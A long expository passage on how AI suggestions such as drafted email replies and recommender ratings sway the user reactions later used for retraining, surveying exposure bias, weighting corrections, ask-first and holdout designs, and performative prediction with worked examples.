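The effect on usage is solid because the platform assigned users at random, but the explanation is less certain. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of celebrity entertainment in the boosted users' feeds was only 0.6% higher than in the other group, while the share of games was 3.9% higher. The ranking also takes the time of day into account, so the feeds may have changed partly because people were staying up later. Even if the explanation is right, the recommender became better at predicting what keeps people watching, which isn't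 the same as learning that they wanted to stay up late.

When people act without a suggestion, they also give the system some data about options it didn't show. *Bridging Passive and Active* (2026) describes a system that suggests ways to start a conversation and learns from both what users click and what they type themselves. In a live test, this raised the number of different suggestions that users saw by 30.65%, but raised the share of people who used the feature by only 0.54%.

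### What happens if nobody corrects for exposure

Exposure bias can grow when a company retrains a system on reactions to its own suggestions. Much of the research on this uses simulated people, because researchers know their preferences and can compare the results with them.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users who each picked one item per round. With a recommender trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike and then recovered. With one retrained every round, users with similar tastes chose more of the same items than they would have with a recommender that knew their tastes perfectly. This happened with every recommender except the one that made random suggestions. The similarity kept growing without a matching gain in benefit to users,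 and the users whose choices became most like their neighbours' tended to benefit least.

Some of this follows from how Chaney and colleagues designed their simulated users. On average, the users already knew 98% of an item's value to them, so a recommender could add little to what they knew. But they would choose the tenth item on a list over the first only if it looked more than six times as valuable. A recommender could therefore do these users more harm than good. The retrained recommenders also started with less data than the ones trained once, so retraining was not the only difference between them. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026), which simulates where city residents go, isolates the effect of retraining better because it compares each retrained algorithm with an otherwise identical copy that is never retrained.

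*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations based on data from online shopping and music streaming. As simulated users followed more recommendations, each user's consumption could become more varied, while overall demand often concentrated on popular items. Both can happen if everyone branches out to the same popular items. So a user's varied history doesn't show that the system has represented that user's tastes well.

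Schmit and Riquelme proved in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems* (2017) that average ratings can stay wrong however many people contribute, because people choose what to rate based on both the system's ranking and their own tastes. Suppose a viewer with no special reason to like either film would give film A 3.5 stars and film B 3.2. Each viewer has a 50% chance of having a special reason to like each film, perhaps a favourite actor, which adds a star to their rating. The system ranks A slightly higher, so viewers choose A unless they have a special reason to see B and none to see A.

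A quarter of viewers choose B, and all of them have a special reason to like it, so B averages 4.2. Two-thirds of the viewers who choose A have a special reason to like it, so A averages 4.17. The worse film now has the better average because only its fans watched it. Schmit and Riquelme proved their result for all-or-nothing tastes like these, and found the same problem in simulations with other kinds of taste.

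They also proved that if the ratings were unbiased and tastes varied enough, people would try every item often enough for the system to learn efficiently without deliberate exploration. A film site may come close to this, since viewers can pick anything in the catalogue. A mail assistant that shows one draft does not, because its users can't accept a draft it didn't write.

Two other papers try to remove a recommender's effect on its own data. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) use only a single table of ratings, with no record of what the system recommended. They treat each rating as either a true preference or the result of a recommendation, and acknowledge that telling these apart requires strong assumptions. They assume that the system recommends items similar to those people have already rated, that people follow recommendations at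 a constant rate, and that true preferences remain the stronger influence.

Under these assumptions, a recommender exaggerates the strongest patterns in the ratings, such as a tendency for the same people to like action films and science fiction. The method breaks the table into patterns and shrinks each one. If s is a pattern's observed strength and α measures how strong the feedback is, the true strength is

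(√(1 + 4αs²) − 1) / (2αs)

With α at 1, a pattern with an observed strength of 2 shrinks to 0.78, while one of 0.5 shrinks only to 0.41.

The method worked well on simulated data, where Sinha and colleagues knew which ratings came from recommendations. On real data, they could check only whether the results were plausible. The method flagged 4% to 5% of ratings in a joke dataset with no recommender, 27% at Netflix, and 28% to 38% in three datasets from the film site MovieLens. In a music experiment, it flagged 15% when people could see what others had downloaded, but also 11% when they couldn't, so a flag is weak evidence about any single rating. Sinha and colleagues also set α to 1 for all the real data instead of estimating it.

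*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) uses the system's own records instead. In its example, one person likes drama and horror, and another likes drama and science fiction. If the system happens to recommend a drama to both, both rate it highly, so the system recommends more dramas and models the two as having the same taste. Past ratings affect new recommendations only through the system's current predictions. To correct for the system's choices, it is therefore enough to weight each rating by the inverse of the probability that the system would have made that recommendation given its predictions at the time.

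A recommender that never shows the same film twice breaks the rule that propensities must be above zero, because the probability of showing a film drops to zero once the person has seen it. Krauth and colleagues fill the gap with the person's reaction from a round in which the film could still appear. This assumes the person would react the same way in any round, so it fails if recommendations have changed their taste in the meantime. The method outperformed earlier corrections, but only in simulations. In a preliminary test with their simulated users, Chaney and colleagues also found that weighting made choices less alike and increased how much users benefited.

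### What weighting leaves unchanged

Weighting changes how much each answer counts, but it can't correct an answer that the suggestion itself influenced. Suppose users accept a call for 80% of family messages but would have offered one unprompted for only 60%, and accept the rest because pressing send is easy. The log still has 370 acceptances and weighting still gives 50%, but users want to offer a call for only 40% of all messages. The 50% correctly estimates how often they would accept a call if the assistant always drafted one. Weighting can also magnify a distortion, since one careless acceptance for a work message counts as ten.

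Evidence from real users indicates that a suggestion does more than make an option visible. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) randomly varied which films MovieLens recommended to each user and asked people what they expected of films they hadn't seen. Recommendations increased viewing by more than drawing attention to a film could explain, partly because they changed people's expectations. A propensity measures only the chance that a film appeared on the screen, not how seeing it there changed the viewer's opinion.

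Collecting more reactions may not help. *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021), a theoretical study, finds that when recommendations are accurate, people tend to follow them blindly, and the system stops learning from what they do. Exploration can't remove the distortion either. If the assistant drafted a call for all 1,000 messages, no reactions would need weighting, but 100 of the 500 acceptances would still be for calls that users wouldn't have offered on their own.

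## Asking in ways that depend less on the suggestion

The simplest way to learn whether Ruth would have offered a phone call on her own is to ask her before the assistant writes a draft. Her answer then doesn't need correcting for the draft's influence.

### Ask before showing

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw an AI's predictions alongside each image. Others recorded their own diagnosis first, then saw the predictions and could revise it.

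The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They took about as long as the others and rarely changed an answer, but they found the AI less useful. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so showing its predictions at the start slightly improved the diagnoses. But their employer also used the AI to help radiologists label data for training AI. Asking for the radiologist's answer first makes more sense there, because a diagnosis that just repeats the AI's prediction is useless for training.

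Fogliato and colleagues review three earlier experiments with non-experts, which gave mixed results. When people answered before seeing the suggestion, one experiment found slightly better predictions, one found no difference, and one found that people relied less on wrong advice. These results concern the final decision, but a system that learns from people can use the first answer, which the suggestion can't have influenced.

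An AI that asks for a person's own answer before showing its suggestion has to store that first answer separately. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had already made their own estimate still moved 51% of the way to the AI's, and they moved further under time pressure. Training on their final estimates would bring back much of the anchoring that asking first was meant to avoid.

It also helps to record how sure people are. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. Only 27 people took part, but we would expect this pattern if people treat suggestions partly as information.

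Ruth won't want to write a full reply before seeing a draft meant to save her the trouble. The assistant could instead show three buttons (yes, no and later) and draft whichever reply she picks. She only has to tap once, and because she decides before seeing the draft, it influences only the wording of her reply.

An easier option is to show Ruth the draft only after she has read the email. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), 289 people made numerical estimates after seeing an anchor and some background information. Their estimates ended up 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when they saw the anchor first, and 68% of the way when they saw the background first. If people would have been right on average without the anchor, reading the background first reduced the anchor's effect from 0.49 to 0.32, or by about a third.

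Wang, Goyal and colleagues found a similar order effect in shopping (*First Impressions*, 2026). They showed 278 people descriptions of four Amazon products, followed by an AI summary of the reviews and some actual reviews, in either order. The summary had more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summary sometimes affected their judgement more. So a team can't measure a suggestion's influence by asking people how much it influenced them.

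### Keep a random sample with no suggestion

Asking people what they want before showing every suggestion would annoy them, so a team could instead withhold the suggestion on a small random share of occasions. The answers show what people choose without a suggestion, and the team can use them to check what it infers from the rest of the log.

Schroeder and colleagues could measure how much GPT-4's suggestions inflated its apparent accuracy only because some annotators had worked without them. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored as much as 0.56 higher for some labels when the annotators had seen its suggestions. A company that shows suggestions to every annotator cannot detect this inflation.

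The sample of emails without a suggested draft must be random. If the assistant withholds drafts only when it is unsure what to write, the answers people give without a suggestion will come mostly from difficult emails.

When the team withholds drafts, users have to type more, and the team must sort their replies into yes, no and other. It must also count unanswered emails, because some people might accept a drafted yes but never reply without one. Leaving those emails out would make the suggestion's effect look smaller than it is.

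### Offer a contrast and leave off the score

With a single draft, Ruth chooses between pressing send and writing her own reply. If the assistant drafts both a yes and a no, either answer takes one tap. The log also records which drafts she chose between, though not any other replies she considered. The order should be random, since people may favour whichever draft comes first. But Ruth then has to read two drafts, one of which will often be useless.

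Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compared six ways of asking 360 people about text summaries and colour-corrected images, including rating one item, choosing between two and ranking several. They recommend showing several options together and letting people say how far apart the options are, because people are poor at absolute judgements and a choice between two options conveys little information. All six versions had an "I don't know" button, so the study can't show how much the button helps.

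Recommender systems often show a predicted rating with each item. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) tested whether displaying this prediction differently would reduce its influence on people's own ratings. They raised or lowered a real system's predictions for jokes by one star and showed them in seven formats. The table gives the average gap between people's ratings after raised and lowered predictions, after subtracting the system's original prediction from each rating.

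| Display | Gap in ratings, in stars |
|---|---|
| Exact number | 0.80 |
| Approximate number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
| Exact position on a bar | 0.49 |
| Approximate position on a bar | 0.48 |
| Two categories only | 0.45 |

The raised and lowered predictions were two stars apart, so the exact number had a pull of 0.40 and the exact bar about 0.25. No display removed the effect. Some of the differences between displays may be due to chance, but graphical displays as a group had a clearly smaller effect than numbers.

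Adomavicius and colleagues also varied how people gave their own ratings. The gap averaged 0.75 stars when people saw the prediction and gave their rating in the same format, whether numbers or bars, and 0.52 when the formats differed. A site that shows predictions as numbers could therefore ask for ratings on a bar, which is an easy change.

Leaving out the predicted rating seems to work better. In *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings* (2021), the same team ran three laboratory experiments on lists of top recommendations. The lists had no discernible effect on how people rated the items afterwards, unless they included numerical ratings, which biased people's own ratings. Showing other people's average rating instead of a personal prediction doesn't help, because it biases ratings about as much, according to the team's 2022 review.

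Top lists still determine which items people try, so they don't remove exposure bias. The remedy would also be incomplete for a mail assistant, because a draft influences the user even without a score. The assistant can at least avoid labelling one of two drafts "92% match".

### Make saying no as easy as saying yes

If Ruth can send a draft with one tap but has to type a paragraph to decline, the log partly measures how much she dislikes typing. Beck and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong figures when they had to type corrections. An assistant could offer equal-sized buttons for "send", "decline politely" and "I'll write my own". Sending and declining would then take equal effort, but Ruth may still take the draft as advice.

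Giving either answer should also require an action. In the X-ray study, every finding defaulted to "no" until the radiologist changed it. That saved clicks, because only about 7% of the findings were present. But a radiologist who ruled out a fracture and one who never looked for one would leave identical records.

Making rejection easy also has drawbacks. Some people will dismiss good drafts without reading them, and the assistant can't learn what was wrong from a bare "no". Asking for a reason after a few randomly chosen rejections would provide some of that information without making every rejection tedious.

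### Record later reversals, which can also show that a suggestion helped

Events after Ruth's first click can show whether she regretted what she did with the draft. If she accepts the Friday deadline and then asks for another week on Thursday, the log should connect the two messages. Her edits before sending also matter, because deleting one sentence is a very different reaction from rewriting the whole draft.

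Reversals can be difficult to interpret. Ruth may ask for another week only because a child is ill. The absence of a reversal proves little, because people find it hard to go back on a decision. Tracking reversals also means reading more of Ruth's mail, which she may not want.

A later judgement can also show that a suggestion helped someone discover what they wanted. In *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006) studied students looking for housing. The students stated a few preferences, looked at six flats, and added or changed preferences in response. One version of the tool showed the six best matches, while the other showed the three best matches and three flats that would appeal to someone with a preference the student hadn't mentioned. For example, a student who had asked only for low rent might see a slightly more expensive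 flat near the university and realise that distance mattered.

Forty students searched for a flat both with and without the contrasting suggestions, half in each order. They then went through all 100 flats and named their favourite. On average, they stated 5.8 preferences with the suggestions and 4.8 without. Among those who began without the suggestions, 45% had picked their favourite after the first search and 80% after the second, which included the suggestions. In the other group, 72% had picked it after searching with the suggestions and 67% after searching again without them.

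The second search may have gone better partly because of practice, so the fairest comparison is between the two groups' first searches, where accuracy was 45% and 72%. With about 20 people in each group, that difference has a standard error of about 15 points, so it could be due to chance. But the second group's accuracy didn't improve on its second search, which suggests that practice alone doesn't explain the first group's gain.

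Students chose flats with about 7% higher rents when they had the suggestions. Viappiani and colleagues treat this as a sign of satisfaction, since people pay more for a flat they like better. But the suggestions could also have persuaded students to spend more. In the final review, each student compared the chosen flat with every other flat, which makes it more plausible that the suggestions helped students discover what they wanted. But the review came after the suggestions, so it can't rule out that they had changed what the student wanted.

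This is a serious objection to treating people's answers before a suggestion as their true ones, because they may not yet know what matters to them. But both versions of the tool showed examples, so the experiment supports using contrasting suggestions rather than similar ones, but it didn't compare suggestions with none. A team could keep the answers from before and after the suggestion, and give more weight to the later one if the person still agrees with it after seeing the alternatives.

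### Repeat some questions with a different suggestion

Suppose the assistant drafts a yes to one request for comments and a no to a similar request the next week. If Ruth sends both, she was probably following the drafts. Repeating the question with the same suggestion wouldn't reveal this.

In the study of rating displays, each person saw raised, lowered and unaltered predictions for different jokes. Comparing each person's ratings with their own other ratings removes differences in how generously people rate. This comparison is harder with emails, because no two requests are the same and a deliberately unsuitable draft is irritating. The safest features to vary are those such as the greeting, where a change won't commit Ruth to anything.

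Repeating a question a few times also shows little about an individual. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied how people rated replies from AI models, with a median of six conversations per person. Their statistical model indicated that people differed consistently in how much they rewarded features such as length. But estimates for the same person from two halves of their conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02. Repeated questions are therefore more useful for estimating how much suggestions sway users on average than for correcting Ruth's answers.

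### Training people to answer as the model assumes

All these designs try to reduce the suggestion's influence on people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead influence people deliberately, so that their answers match the response model the learner already uses. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle driving across a grid. The vehicle lost one point for each move, and earned one for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination. A person could sensibly judge a clip by its "partial return", which is the sum of the points earned during it, or by its "regret", which is how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible ones.

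Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the destination. In one clip it drives three moves away and picks up a coin, scoring −2. In the other it drives three moves towards the destination, scoring −3. The first clip is better by partial return, but the second is better by regret. The best possible total from the start was 45. After the first clip the vehicle can reach at most −2 + 50 − 8 = 40, a regret of 5, while after the second it can still reach 45, a regret of 0. A learner that assumes a person is judging by one method when they are using the other will misread their choice.

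Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions:

- **Showing the calculation.** With about 40 people in each group, displaying each clip's partial return or regret made answers fit the corresponding model better, and the learned rewards improved. This requires knowing the true reward, so it isn't a practical method.
- **Training.** With ten people in each group, teaching either method made answers fit it better. The regret group's answers also produced better learned rewards, but the partial-return group's produced worse ones. When people moved to a new game after training, only the partial-return training still changed their answers significantly.
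- **Changing the question.** With nine people in each group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards partial return. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to promote a third model significantly moved people towards regret instead.

Such training can remove a distortion or add one, depending on why people's answers differ from what the model predicts. If people can't tell whether to judge the points so far or the vehicle's prospects, a clearer question removes the ambiguity. But if they understand the question and have a good reason to judge differently, training teaches them to ignore it. In the experiment with the new game, untrained people's answers already fitted regret better than trained people's answers fitted partial return, which is a reason to change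 the model instead of training people.

Partial-return training produced worse rewards, so a better fit doesn't guarantee a better reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse rewards to the difficulty of working out a unique reward from that kind of answer. Training also weakens fit as a check on the response model, because once people have learned to follow it, a good fit no longer shows that the model described them correctly.

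The participants had all learned the same scoring rules, so the experiments could change how they applied a goal without changing the goal. Ruth has no such rules for her emails, so teaching her to judge drafts by how quickly they clear her inbox might also change what she wants from her mail. These experiments can't show whether it would.

### Having a model ask questions

An assistant could also ask Ruth about her preferences instead of inferring them from drafts. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes and then predicted their answers to new cases. Each person's topic was which articles they wanted to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some of the 388 participants instead wrote a description of their preferences or labelled examples.

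GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than people's own descriptions in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three subjects, although the result for moral questions could be due to chance. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description. Descriptions also left things out. For example, one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk but later accepted one that ended in .edu.

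But questions can lead people too. GPT-4 asked whether it is ethical to steal bread from a large corporation that wouldn't notice the loss, and that last detail is an argument for yes. Even a neutral question directs attention to its subject. Viappiani and colleagues give the example of a student who wants an unfurnished flat near the university. If the system asks whether she prefers a room, a studio or an apartment, she may say "apartment" because apartments are more often unfurnished. The system then ranks apartments above the flat that would suit her best, an unfurnished studio five minutes from the university.

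To check whether the conversations had changed people's views, Li and colleagues compared answers to the test cases from people GPT-4 had questioned and people who had only described their views in writing. They found no shift. This suggests there were no large changes, but with 20 to 30 people for each method and subject, the comparison could easily miss a shift of ten points on any one case. It also covered only judgements made after the conversation, so it doesn't show whether leading questions had distorted the answers GPT-4 learned from.

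Asking Ruth "Shall I tell them yes, by Friday?" still suggests an answer. Asking "What would you like to say?" is less leading but takes her more effort to answer.

### Checking acceptances against stated preferences

A team might try to catch distorted acceptances by comparing them with what people say they want. If Ruth says she values brevity but accepts long drafts, the drafts may be influencing her. Chen and colleagues show when this check could work. They used the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people said how important seven qualities were to them, such as factuality, safety and creativity, and then rated 29,347 replies from 1 to 100.

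Length, which the survey hadn't mentioned, had the strongest influence on ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a rating 5.6 points higher. People who said a quality was important did not, on average, give more weight to the textual feature meant to measure it, such as the density of names and numbers for factuality. But they did give higher ratings to models that other people had perceived as strong on that quality. People's stated priorities were therefore reflected in their ratings, but in a way that was hard to measure from the text.

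Specific requests were more useful. People who had asked for shorter replies in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones, and people who had asked for longer replies gave more. The search software found only about a fifth of these requests in the comments, so the true relationship could be stronger or weaker. People also made the requests in response to replies they had seen, so the requests weren't independent of the system's output.

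A general statement such as "I value helpfulness" is therefore a poor check on whether Ruth really wanted the drafts she accepted. "Keep my replies under three sentences" is a better check because a team can count how often she accepts drafts that break the rule. Even then, she might have accepted a longer draft because she had changed her mind or because that particular email needed a longer answer.

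Stated preferences also did little to improve predictions. A model that used the same weights for everyone put pairs of replies in the same order as people's ratings 65.8% of the time. Adding personal information raised this by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model without personal information raised it by 1.11. But the ratings included distortions, so a prediction that correctly departed from a distorted rating would count as a failure. These results therefore don't settle whether stated preferences can be used to detect distortions.

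### How many suggestion-free answers a team needs

Suppose 80% of users send a yes when the assistant drafts one. To find out whether only 70% would say yes without a draft, the team randomly withholds some of the drafts that would have said yes and records what users write instead.

The existing log contains so many answers that we can treat the 80% as exact. The share from n suggestion-free answers has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% threshold for significance, the team needs the ten-point shift to be about 2.8 standard errors. That gives

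n = 2.8² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² ≈ 165

A new product with no log would need about 290 answers with a draft and 290 without one. Other questions require more answers given without a suggestion, even with a large log.

| What the team wants to detect | Suggestion-free answers |
|---|---|
| A 10-point shift across all users | 165 |
| The same shift, with five answers per user that have a correlation of 0.2 | about 300 |
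| A 10-point shift in each of ten kinds of email | about 1,650 |
| A 5-point shift across all users, from 80% to 75% | about 590 |

The second row is higher because five answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of five people. With a correlation of 0.2, the team must multiply the total by 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8.

A service that drafts 10,000 yeses a day could withhold 1% of them and collect 165 answers in two days. To measure the shift for Ruth alone, the assistant would need that many answers from her. If it drafts ten yeses for her each working day and withholds 5% of them, she gives one suggestion-free answer every two working days, so collecting 165 would take 330 working days. Her preferences may have changed by then.

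## Retraining on answers the system has influenced

By the time a team has measured how far the drafts sway Ruth, the assistant may have changed. Cursor retrains Tab about every two hours on reactions to the previous version. Each new version makes different suggestions, which draw different reactions, and those shape the next version. In a feedback loop like this, an error in the first suggestions may fade after a few rounds or become permanent.

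### Predictions that change what they predict

Economists worried about this problem long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because a forecast that people believe changes what they do. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon replied in the 1950s that a forecast can still come true after everyone has reacted to it, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe in their survey *Performative Prediction*. Suppose the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. On a graph of outcome against forecast, the curve starts on or above the diagonal where the two are equal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal at some point, and the forecast at that point comes true.

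Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the idea into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if using it changes the outcome it predicts. In the paper, θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that arrive when that model is in use. For the mail assistant, D(θ) would be the log of drafts and replies under version θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes the data would be the same whichever model was in use.

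Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, meaning the size of model θ's error on a piece of data z. A performatively stable model is one that retraining on the data it brings about leaves unchanged:

θ_stable = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) on data from D(θ_stable)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss after people have reacted to it:

θ_optimal = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) on data from D(θ)

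The stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data that results from using it. It may not be the optimal model, which has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that results from its own use.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In a version with round numbers, the chance of heads is 0.6 + 0.2f when the forecast is f. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. With a forecast of 83%, the coin lands heads only 77% of the time, but the average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of reducing error steering, as opposed to learning.

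### When retraining settles down

Retraining, in its idealised form, finds the best model for the data that the last model brought about, puts it into use and repeats. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ / β

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly the data respond to the model. When the parameters change by one unit, the data move by at most ε. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance you would have to move the points of one to turn it into the other.
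- The strong convexity, γ, says how sharply the loss rises on either side of the best model. If the loss has a flat bottom, γ is zero and many models are equally good.
- The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit. A lower β means a smoother loss.

If the model changes by one unit, the data shift by up to ε. That changes the slope of the loss by up to εβ, which moves the best model by up to εβ/γ. When εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining changes the model less than the round before and leaves it at most εβ/γ times as far from the stable model.

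Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. One of their examples works like a traffic forecast. Suppose drivers avoid a road if an app forecasts that it will be at least half full, and fill it otherwise. If the app forecasts a full road, the road stays empty. The retrained app then forecasts an empty road, and the road fills up. The forecasts alternate forever, and no stable forecast exists. In another example, the loss is a straight line, with no curvature, and retraining jumps between two extremes however weakly the data respond to the model.

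If a condition is missing, retraining may still converge but is no longer guaranteed to, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). The designer can also retrain the system on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that this method converges for a broader class of problems.

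A traffic app shows why this can help. Suppose 300 cars use a road when the app forecasts 300, and each extra car in the forecast keeps 1.2 cars away. A forecast of 400 then brings 180 cars. If the app uses each turnout as its next forecast, the forecast of 180 brings 444 cars and the forecast of 444 brings 127, so the swings keep growing. If it instead forecasts the average of the last two turnouts, its forecast after turnouts of 180 and 444 is 312, and the swings gradually die out around 300.

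The theorem doesn't directly cover the neural networks behind most AI assistants, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) redefines D so that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This assumption suits acceptance data better, since two networks with different parameters but identical suggestions should get the same reactions.

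### One film, three kinds of reaction

Suppose a viewer's own value for a film is 3 stars and the system first suggests 4. After each answer, the system retrains and suggests the rating that answer indicated. The viewer's reactions determine whether its suggestions ever reach 3.

Suppose a viewer with a fixed taste would give a rating of 3 without a suggestion, but the system suggests 4. If a suggestion pulls the answer a fraction k = 0.4 of the way towards it, the viewer answers 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. The system uses each answer as its next suggestion, so the next two answers are 3.16 and 3.06. The suggestions approach 3, with each round removing 60% of the remaining error, even though nobody has measured k or subtracted the pull.

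The theorem predicts this. If the loss is half the squared error, β and γ are both 1, so retraining converges whenever ε is below 1. Here ε equals k, because moving the suggestion by one star moves the answer by 0.4 stars.

Retraining on biased answers can therefore remove the bias, but only if the system keeps following the latest answers. If the system suggests the average of all the answers so far, its suggestion after three rounds of retraining is still 3.22, whereas it is 3.06 if the system uses only the latest answer. The older answers were responses to worse suggestions, so including them preserves more of the bias, although older data do steady a system that overshoots.

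Retraining, like subtracting an average k, gives the wrong result when easily swayed viewers have different tastes from the rest. Suppose half the viewers have a k of 0.8 and value the film at 2, while the rest have a k of 0 and value it at 3. A number shown to everyone then settles at 2.83, the same result as subtraction gave, instead of the true average of 2.5. The easily swayed viewers count for less because they mostly repeat the number they see.

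Now suppose a viewer with a fixed taste can only accept or reject the suggested number, and accepts anything within one star of their own value. They accept a suggestion of 4. Acceptance gives the system no signal to change its suggestion, so it suggests 4 again and the error never shrinks.

Every suggestion from 2 to 4 is stable for this viewer, so where the system ends up depends on where it starts. A system that first tried 5 and came down by half a star after each rejection would also stop at 4, the worst suggestion the viewer will tolerate. The theorem doesn't apply, because a loss that counts rejections is flat between 2 and 4. Treating an accepted 4 as a rating of 4 doesn't help either, because within that range the viewer's rating would always match the suggestion, as if k were 1.

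Exploration would help. A system that sometimes tried other numbers would find that the viewer accepts 2 and 4 but rejects 1.5 and 4.5, and could estimate that the viewer's own value is midway between those limits. That estimate is right only if the viewer is equally tolerant in both directions.

**A rating from a viewer whose taste drifts.** Let k be 0.4 again, but after each answer the viewer's own value also moves a tenth of the way toward the suggestion they just saw. The first answer is still 3.4, but the viewer's own value is now 3.1. The gap between the suggestion and the viewer's own value shrinks by 70% each round, and both approach 22/7, or about 3.14.

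| Round | Fixed taste, rating: suggestion | Fixed taste, yes or no: suggestion | Drifting taste: suggestion | Drifting taste: own value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 4 | 3.22 | 3.13 |
| 4 | 3.06 | 4 | 3.17 | 3.14 |
| Eventually | 3 | 4 | 3.14 | 3.14 |

With drift, a seventh of the original one-star error becomes part of the viewer's taste. If the first suggestion had been 2 instead of 4, the system's suggestions and the viewer's taste would have met at 2.86.

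The theorem by Perdomo and colleagues assumes that D stays the same over time, so that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. The drifting viewer violates this assumption, because they answer 3.4 the first time they see a 4 and would answer 3.46 the second time. If the system kept suggesting 4, their taste and answers would both gradually rise to 4, so in the long run this viewer's k is 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an extension by Brown and colleagues (2022) in which the data can depend on the past and retraining still converges under a broader notion of sensitivity.

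If the system retrains only after every ten ratings and learns from their average, the viewer's taste has more time to shift toward each mistaken suggestion. The taste and the suggestions then settle near 3.63 instead of 3.14.

### Why a stable model can look perfect

In all three examples, the system ends up with data that fit its suggestions exactly. The logged ratings equal the suggested ones, or the acceptance rate is 100%. But only the viewer who gives ratings and has a fixed taste ends up with a suggestion that matches what they wanted at the start.

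A team can check whether a model is stable by collecting new data and retraining. If the new model does no better, the original is stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the data at a stable point never refute the model, and compare such points to echo chambers, where "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs". A different model might do better on the data its own use would produce, but those data don't exist until someone deploys it.

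Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together if changing the model shifts the data only slightly and the loss function curves sharply. This is more reassuring for someone who wants accurate predictions than for someone who wants to know what people value, because neither definition includes what people would have chosen without the system. For the viewer who answers yes or no, a suggestion of 4 is both stable and optimal because its acceptance rate is already 100%.

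The drifting viewer's log is identical to that of a viewer with a fixed taste of 3.14 and a k of 0.3, who would also answer 3.4 to a suggestion of 4, then 3.22, then 3.17. No analysis of this log could therefore show that the viewer's taste had changed. A rating from before the first suggestion would show it, because the drifting viewer would say 3 and the fixed one 3.14. Random suggestions to many similar viewers would also help, because the estimated k would be 0.4 for drifting viewers rather than 0.3.

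### Finding the effect of predictions in a log

In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) worked out when a log is enough to separate the effect of a prediction from everything else that affects the outcome. They wanted to know what a person with given features would do if the system showed them a different prediction. In the film example, the features are whatever the system knows about the viewer and the film, the prediction is the suggested rating, and the outcome is the viewer's answer.

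Their basic result is that if the system always makes the same prediction for the same features, no one can work out the prediction's effect from the log without further assumptions. For example, if every viewer of a certain kind sees a 4 and answers 3.4, their k could be 0 or 0.4. If the next version suggests 2, they will answer 3.4 in the first case and 2.6 in the second.

A team that ignores the effect will therefore misjudge new versions. If the team measures squared error and the effect has a constant strength k, the extra error is k² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. For example, if k is 0.4 and the new suggestions each differ from the old ones by one star, the extra squared error is 0.16, equivalent to being off by 0.4 stars.

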